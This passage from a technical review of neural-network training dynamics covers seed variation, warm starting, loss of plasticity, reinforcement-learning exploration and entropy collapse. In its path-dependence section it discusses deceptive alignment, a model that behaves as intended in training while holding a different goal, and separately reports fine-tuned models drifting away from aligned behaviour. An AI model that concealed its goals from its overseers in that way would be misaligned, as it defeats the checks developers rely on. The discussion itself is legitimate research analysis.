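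If the formula is right, the wait depends on how many parts are missing, not on how many the finished ability has. Dong trained small transformers on parities of three, four and five bits, after preparing them so that three parts were always missing. The median waits were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. These are close, but each setting had only 8 to 16 runs and every uncertainty interval included the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

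Repeated chance attempts should also make the wait memoryless, so a run that has already waited a long time is no closer to success than a new one. The waits of 60 runs were close to memoryless in the hardest settings and almost constant in the easiest. Barak and colleagues had found steady hidden progress on parities, with no sign of lucky early successes. Dong suggests that his smaller batches were too noisy for such steady progress. He also cites earlier measurements in which waits were nearly constant without batch noise, which would mean that the noise, not the starting weights, causes the variation.

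The formula's main success on language models is predicting when induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. They formed after about 1.24 times as many training steps as a simpler head on which they depend. Dong measured this ratio on five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction heads would form in six others, with a median error of 5 per cent. Five of the six were Pythia variants trained on text with duplicates removed, so they were hardly new cases. All six predictions fell within the 25 per cent margin he had set in advance, but guessing that both heads form at the same step would also have met that margin, with an error of about 19 per cent.

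Dong withdrew part of another test because the networks had found a shortcut. They were supposed to produce the sum of the K preceding tokens, modulo 64. Where two tokens in a row follow this rule, subtracting one sum from the other gives

s_t = 2s_(t−1) − s_(t−K−1),

which requires only two earlier tokens however large K is. The networks learned the true sum when K was 2 and the shortcut when it was 3 or more. Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was then 6 per cent or less. The wait also stopped growing, from 1,738 steps at K = 3 to 962 at K = 6. Training had reached the solution that was quicker to find, although the other one was right everywhere.

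The rate law is a recent proposal by Dong, a single independent researcher, who also ran these tests. When he varied K directly, from 2 to 4, an exponential, a power law and a straight line fitted the waits about equally well. Other groups would need to repeat the experiments, preferably on models larger than his largest, which had 1.4 billion weights. Dong also applies the law to loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for too long on other data can no longer learn something new.

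### Why smooth scaling curves are weak evidence against traps

The loss of language models falls smoothly as the models and their training data grow, approximately as a power law. The curve would be just as smooth if every run stalled at a similar level, so its smoothness does not show that training avoids getting trapped. Suppose the lowest loss that a model with N weights can reach is E + AN^(−α), and every run ends 2 per cent above it. The measured losses are then 1.02E + 1.02AN^(−α), which is a power law with the same exponent, so no fit to them could reveal the gap. Quenches of the pure p-spin glass from a high temperature similarly all stall at the same threshold energy.

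Close agreement between seeds has the same weakness, because the loss is the sum of many small contributions. Baherwani and colleagues favour a view they attribute to Michaud and colleagues, that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, each lowers the loss by 0.0001, and a run learns each one independently with probability 0.9. The missing skills then add 0.1 to the loss on average, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.003, even though two runs typically differ on about 1,800 skills.

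Researchers can find a shortfall that all runs share only by changing the training so that the same network does better. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with models of 160M parameters, training them first on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. After 5,000 steps on text, these models had a lower loss than models trained only on text. The ordinary runs had therefore not reached the lowest loss the network could achieve at that stage, however closely their results agreed. The experiment used four seeds and stopped early in training, so the ordinary runs may have been slow rather than trapped.

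### Learning-rate decay as cooling

The learning rate usually falls towards the end of language-model training, and the loss often drops noticeably when it does. Wen and colleagues explained this in 2024 by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. The weights drift slowly downstream along the valley floor while noise pushes them from side to side. A high learning rate speeds up the drift but keeps the weights high on the valley walls. When the learning rate falls, the weights settle towards the floor, and the progress that the noise had hidden shows up in the loss.

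The size of the drop follows from the effective temperature T, which is ηs²/2 when the gradient noise across the valley has variance s². As in the toy valley of Di Carlo and colleagues, the mean squared distance from the floor is T/k, where k is the curvature across the valley. The average extra loss is k/2 times this, or T/2, which equals

ηs²/4.

The curvature cancels out, so steep and gentle directions add the same amount of extra loss if the noise is equal. In 2025, Liu and colleagues gave a thermodynamic account of the drop in loss, in which lowering the learning rate removes the extra loss as cooling removes heat.

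Suppose two runs start on the valley floor at a loss of 3.00. After 10,000 steps, the run with the higher learning rate has reached a point where the floor is 0.10 lower, but noise adds 0.10 to its loss. The other run, with a tenth of the learning rate, has reached a point where the floor is only 0.01 lower, and noise adds 0.01. Both now have a loss of 3.00. If the first run cuts its learning rate to a tenth, its loss soon falls to about 2.91.

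A flat loss at a high learning rate is therefore poor evidence that training is trapped, and so is a drop in loss on cooling the learning rate as evidence that it has escaped, since the weights settle into the valley they were already in. If that valley leads to a shortcut, cooling only produces a more accurate version of the shortcut. Comparing fast and slow cooling from the same checkpoint would be a better test, because a glass reaches lower energy when it cools slowly. But the comparison would have to account for the extra time that slow cooling gives the weights to move down the valley.

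Dong argues that the learning rate is not a temperature, because the noise it amplifies is uneven and weakens where gradients are small. In his small networks, raising the learning rate did not help them cross barriers. This conflicts less with the thermodynamic account than it seems to. Even if the noise differs between directions, the extra loss is still η/4 times the total noise variance, so lowering the learning rate still reduces the loss. But that drop does not justify using the exponential formula for the waiting time at a barrier, because the formula does not hold when the noise is uneven.

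Lowering the learning rate also makes it harder to tell when a model has settled. As training proceeds, a Pythia model's answers become steadily more like its final ones, and its internal representations change less from one checkpoint to the next. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the change in representations roughly follows the learning rate, which falls for most of the run. The slowing alone therefore doesn't show that the network is aging like a glass.

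### The dispute over path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a final model depends on the details of its training. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe two extremes without committing to either. They warn that some of the claims grouped under each extreme might be true without the others. Studies that vary the random seed provide evidence on several of these claims.

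| Question | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence | Evidence from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do runs end with different models? | Yes, because they learn different circuits early on | No, the data and the architecture settle the outcome | Similar average scores, but different answers and sometimes different grammatical rules |
| Does a check halfway through predict the final model? | Yes, its main properties hardly change | No, late changes can overturn them | Pythia answers at step 10,000 agree only moderately with the final ones |
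| Do early circuits survive? | Yes, the final model still uses them | Better circuits can replace them | Pythia models kept the few abilities tested, but this does not show that the circuits stayed the same |

Hebbar and Hubinger argue that path dependence affects which goals a model acquires. In one of their examples, one early feature leads to corrigibility, meaning that the model accepts correction, while another leads to deceptive alignment, in which the model behaves as intended during training but has a different goal. If path dependence is high, developers could check for deceptive alignment while the model is still simple and change the training if they find it. But two laboratories using almost the same method might produce models with different goals. If path dependence is low, laboratories should get similar results, but early checks and corrections would be less useful because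 later training could undo the corrections.

One reply in the discussion that followed was that the training path may matter little for the loss but considerably more for particular representations and behaviours. The repeated runs mostly support this, although behaviour does not always vary. The BERT models differed in how well they handled swapped subjects and objects, but they all failed on passives. The evidence on internal mechanisms is weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues found that simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of grammatical information from the models trained with each seed, but two networks can contain the same information and use it differently.

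Checks made halfway through training did not work well on the Pythia models. In the two poor 410M runs, statistics of the weights departed from the normal pattern long before accuracy suffered. But these statistics did not reliably predict final accuracy until after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Agreement between seeds would not show that path dependence is low, because seeds sample only the ordinary randomness of training. If one start in a quadrillion led to a different solution, no seed study would find it, yet a deliberate change early in training might lead nearly every run to that solution. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, changing the training data greatly altered the share of seeds that learned each grammatical rule.

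None of these studies measured a model's goals, and the largest model any of them trained repeatedly from scratch had 410 million weights. The closest parallel is the question-forming task, in which two rules agree on the training questions and the seed affects which one the network learns. No one knows how often this happens with goals in large models. Large models usually also go through reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs become part of its later training data, so small early differences between runs have more chance to grow.

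## Continuing to train an already trained model

Training often starts from weights learned in earlier training, as when a company updates a classifier with new data or a laboratory adapts a language model to a new task. In the solved models, starting closer to the solution greatly shortened the search. But learned weights can also be a worse start than random ones, in which case the earlier training traps the model in a poor solution.

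### Warm starting

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it converged, and then on all of them. They trained another ResNet on all the images from random weights. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one classified 74.4 per cent of new images correctly and the fresh one 78.0 per cent. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (35.0 against 41.4 per cent) and almost absent on an easier collection of house numbers. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, warm-starting lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every data set.

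The same network found a better solution when trained from scratch on the same images. The warm-started network was therefore trapped as judged by accuracy on new images, though not by training loss. The first half of the images was a random sample, so a change in the kind of data cannot explain the gap. Even a few passes through that half lowered the final accuracy.

Ash and Adams also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks then matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so noisier training may have moved them out of the poor region.

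A remedy called shrink and perturb keeps much of that benefit. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds a small random number to each. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, the shrinking multiplies every output by λ^L, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same but the network becomes less confident.

Making the network less confident increases the slope of the loss on examples it has already learned. Suppose a three-layer classifier scores the right answer 7 higher than the wrong one on an old example, and 1 lower on a new example. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this difference is 0.0009 for the old example and 0.73 for the new one, about 800 times as large. With λ = 0.6, the differences shrink to 1.5 and 0.2, and the slopes become 0.18 and 0.55, so the new example's slope is only about three times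 as large as the old one's.

Ash and Adams found that shrink and perturb reduced a similar imbalance in a warm-started ResNet. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, networks with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of freshly trained ones and needed much less training time. Neither adding noise without shrinking nor penalising large weights fully closed the gap. But shrinking also moves the weights back towards zero, where networks tend to learn simple solutions first, so the imbalance may not be the whole cause.

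### Loss of plasticity

A network that goes through many rounds of training can become steadily worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which is poor performance on old examples. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a long sequence of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images. They picked the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

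The network classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports an accuracy of about 77 per cent at that point. Different learning rates changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In another experiment, an 18-layer ResNet learned five CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the old images still in the training set. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

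When a learner produces its own data, continued training can make it worse even if the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot trained with rewards got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every episode, although the ground and the reward had not changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that some ReLUs go dead during the decline, so their weights stop changing. On MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The surviving units also become more alike, which leaves fewer distinct features to build on.

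The weights also grow, which can slow learning by widening the range of curvatures. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 and the shallowest 0.01, gradient descent can use a learning rate of almost 2. The error along the shallow direction then falls by about two thirds in 50 steps. If the steepest curvature rises to 100 and the shallowest stays at 0.01, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, and the same progress takes 5,000 steps.

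Continual backpropagation, a remedy for loss of plasticity, resets a few little-used units during ordinary training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. The lowest-scoring unit gets new random input weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first. In a 512-unit layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the method reset one unit about every 200 steps. With these resets, the network kept its plasticity throughout the experiment.

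Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness to keep learning. Their results are more mixed. A penalty on large weights was enough to keep performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks on the ImageNet pairs, but on the shuffled digits it only slowed the decline, and units kept dying.

Linear networks are a useful comparison because their units cannot die in this way. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Their loss landscapes are also non-convex, so non-convexity alone is not enough to cause loss of plasticity.

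### Later onset in larger language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

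Training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, at least in the larger models. Later it made Vietnamese harder. The two smallest models declined immediately after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights declined after the seventh. The onset followed a power law,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger therefore lasts about seven times longer.

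For a model with a billion weights, the law predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For 70 billion weights, the law predicts an onset after about 60 trillion tokens, four times the 15 trillion in the earlier language model example. But this extrapolates to a model more than 200 times the size of the largest in the experiment, and even some of the eight models in the experiment were far from the fitted line.

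Three small models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, without abrupt changes of language, though one of them did so more slowly. The usual signs of damage, such as inactive units, weight size and the behaviour of attention heads, did not consistently match the decline. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but the 12-million-weight model declined most severely, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

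### Rewards for answers the model already samples

Reinforcement learning can stall for a different reason. When developers use it to train a language model on mathematics or programming, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Nobody shows the model a correct answer, so it can learn only from the correct answers it happens to produce.

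If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. At p = 0.001 this is 1.6 per cent, so the model needs on average 63 rounds of 16 attempts to get its first reward. Common algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a group of 16 failures produces no gradient.

Even with unlimited attempts, the average slope is faint. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the success probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p), and following it gives

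dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

For small p, this is the equation for a target with an information exponent of 3, and it has the same long plateau. If the model is instead given the correct answer and trained to maximise its log-probability, p grows at the rate p(1 − p)². The table compares the two.

| Initial p | Chance of any reward in 16 attempts | Time for p to reach 0.5 from rewards | Time for p to reach 0.5 from shown answers |
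|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 1,000,000 | 15 |

Algorithms that give extra weight to rare successes shorten the times in the third column, but they still get no gradient when every attempt fails. Practice on related problems may also raise p, an effect this model does not include.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a language model's output, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero if one token is certain. During reinforcement learning, entropy often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time and has little chance of finding a better one.

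*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the fall in entropy in eleven open models. According to one summary of the paper, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their total improvement in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. The formula R = b − ae^H fitted the relation between entropy H and test score R. It implies that the score cannot rise above b − a, its value at zero entropy.

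But low entropy is harmful only when the probability concentrates on a wrong answer, since a model that always gives the right answer also has zero entropy. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.1, and each problem has only one wrong answer. Raising all the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them shifts probability towards the likelier answer to each problem, right or wrong, so the success rates become 0.84 and 0.00015. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 35 to 42 per cent, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to about 52 per cent.

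*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens in better-than-average answers, which training makes more probable. Sampling answers more randomly delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). Cui and colleagues' remedies raised scores over those of a standard algorithm by an average of 2.0 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4 per cent in one with 32 billion, according to the entropy mechanism *Recipe* in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library. The collapse had therefore been limiting these models' scores to some extent.

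### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They tested models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, and compared their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

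The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

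The base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics dataset. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the experimenters made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, the model solved slightly more problems at large k, but still fewer than the base model. The choice of algorithm mattered little. For six algorithms, pass@1 after training was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

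Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A distilled model with 7 billion weights beat its base model at every k, so the network could represent better solutions than reinforcement learning had found. This suggests that reinforcement learning lacked useful samples, because distillation supplies answers that the model rarely produces on its own.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported contrary results from ProRL, which continues reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. ProRL also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, and periodically replaces that copy with the current model. When Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a fixed copy, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell greatly.

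The two findings are compatible, because Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model. A "new" ability is also hard to define by sampling. If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77 per cent chance of never solving it in 256 attempts. If training later raises that probability to 0.5, the ability will look new even though the model could occasionally solve the problem before.

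*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it uses a curriculum. The toy model may explain why this could work: if training on easier problems raises p on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.1, the remaining time falls from 1,013 to 13. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to estimate p for each hard problem from many thousands of samples before training, then check whether the problems that become solvable are those where p was small but measurable. The comparisons by Yue and colleagues cover models with 7 to 32 billion weights, so larger models and much longer runs may behave differently.

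### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Developers fine-tune pretrained language models to behave as intended, for example to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Ji and colleagues reported in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to move these models back towards their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and found it stronger in larger models.

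Ordinary forgetting can explain why the aligned behaviour weakens when later training no longer rewards it, but not why the model returns to one particular earlier behaviour. One possible explanation is that pretraining leaves the weights in a wide region of the landscape and fine-tuning moves them only to a narrow region nearby. Noise would then tend to push them back, as it does in the toy valley of Di Carlo and colleagues. If so, the aligned behaviour is metastable, and the wide region reached in pretraining is the trap.

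The modular-addition networks of Zhang, Chan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that volume matters. While the networks memorised new examples, their accuracy on the original training sums stayed at 100 per cent, so it did not show that the rule was weakening. Their loss of accuracy on the test sums depended on which new examples they memorised.

| New examples to memorise | Original test accuracy afterwards, AdamW network | Original test accuracy afterwards, network from a larger region |
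|---|---|---|
| Random | About 75% | About 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

The network from the larger region kept more of the rule even though most of its weight matrices changed more. These networks had only about 215,000 weights and no separate pretraining, so they cannot show why a language model would return to its pretrained behaviour. A better test would be to teach a model two behaviours in both orders, with equal amounts of data, and then train it on neutral text. If the model always drifted towards the first behaviour it learned, the order of training would matter. If the drift followed the amount of data, pretraining might dominate just because it is so much longer.

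### Telling a trap from damage or missing exploration

Some of these failures may occur because training cannot leave a poor solution, and others because the network is damaged or training lacks successful samples. Experimenters could separate these causes by copying a stalled model several times and changing one thing in each copy.

| Cause | Change that should restore learning | Change that should make little difference |
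|---|---|---|
| Missing exploration | Show the model a few correct answers, then return to rewards | Reset inactive units while p stays the same |
| Damage to part of the network | Reset the damaged weights | Sample more answers |
| Energetic barrier | Add enough noise to cross it, or move the weights past it | Continue for longer with small, noiseless steps |

Yue and colleagues' distillation result fits the first row, although they did not return to training on rewards afterwards. Damage explains the warm-started ResNets less well, since they still reached full training accuracy. Their results better match a solution that fits the training data but generalises poorly, where minimising the loss does not push the model towards a different solution.

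Resets are harder to interpret than they look in the table. A reset unit with outgoing weights of zero is in effect an extra neuron, which can turn a bad minimum into a saddle. A network may therefore recover after a reset even if none of its units were dead. As a control, experimenters could add the same number of new units without resetting any existing ones.

Dong came closest to finding which part of a language model is at fault. He trained models on plain text for different lengths of time before adding the repeated passages from which induction heads can form. The later he added them, the longer the models took to learn from them, and beyond a certain point they never did, although the loss on ordinary text kept falling smoothly. Learning resumed in all six runs when he reset the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the attention heads attend to, but in none when he reset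 the value weights, which determine what information the heads pass on.

Dong concludes that the heads had become committed to the earlier data. His resets show which weights mattered, but they would work equally well whether those weights were stuck behind a barrier or had almost no gradient. Tracing low-loss paths from a stalled network to one that recovered after a reset could distinguish these cases. If the loss on the new data falls all the way along some path, a small gradient was holding the network back, not a barrier.
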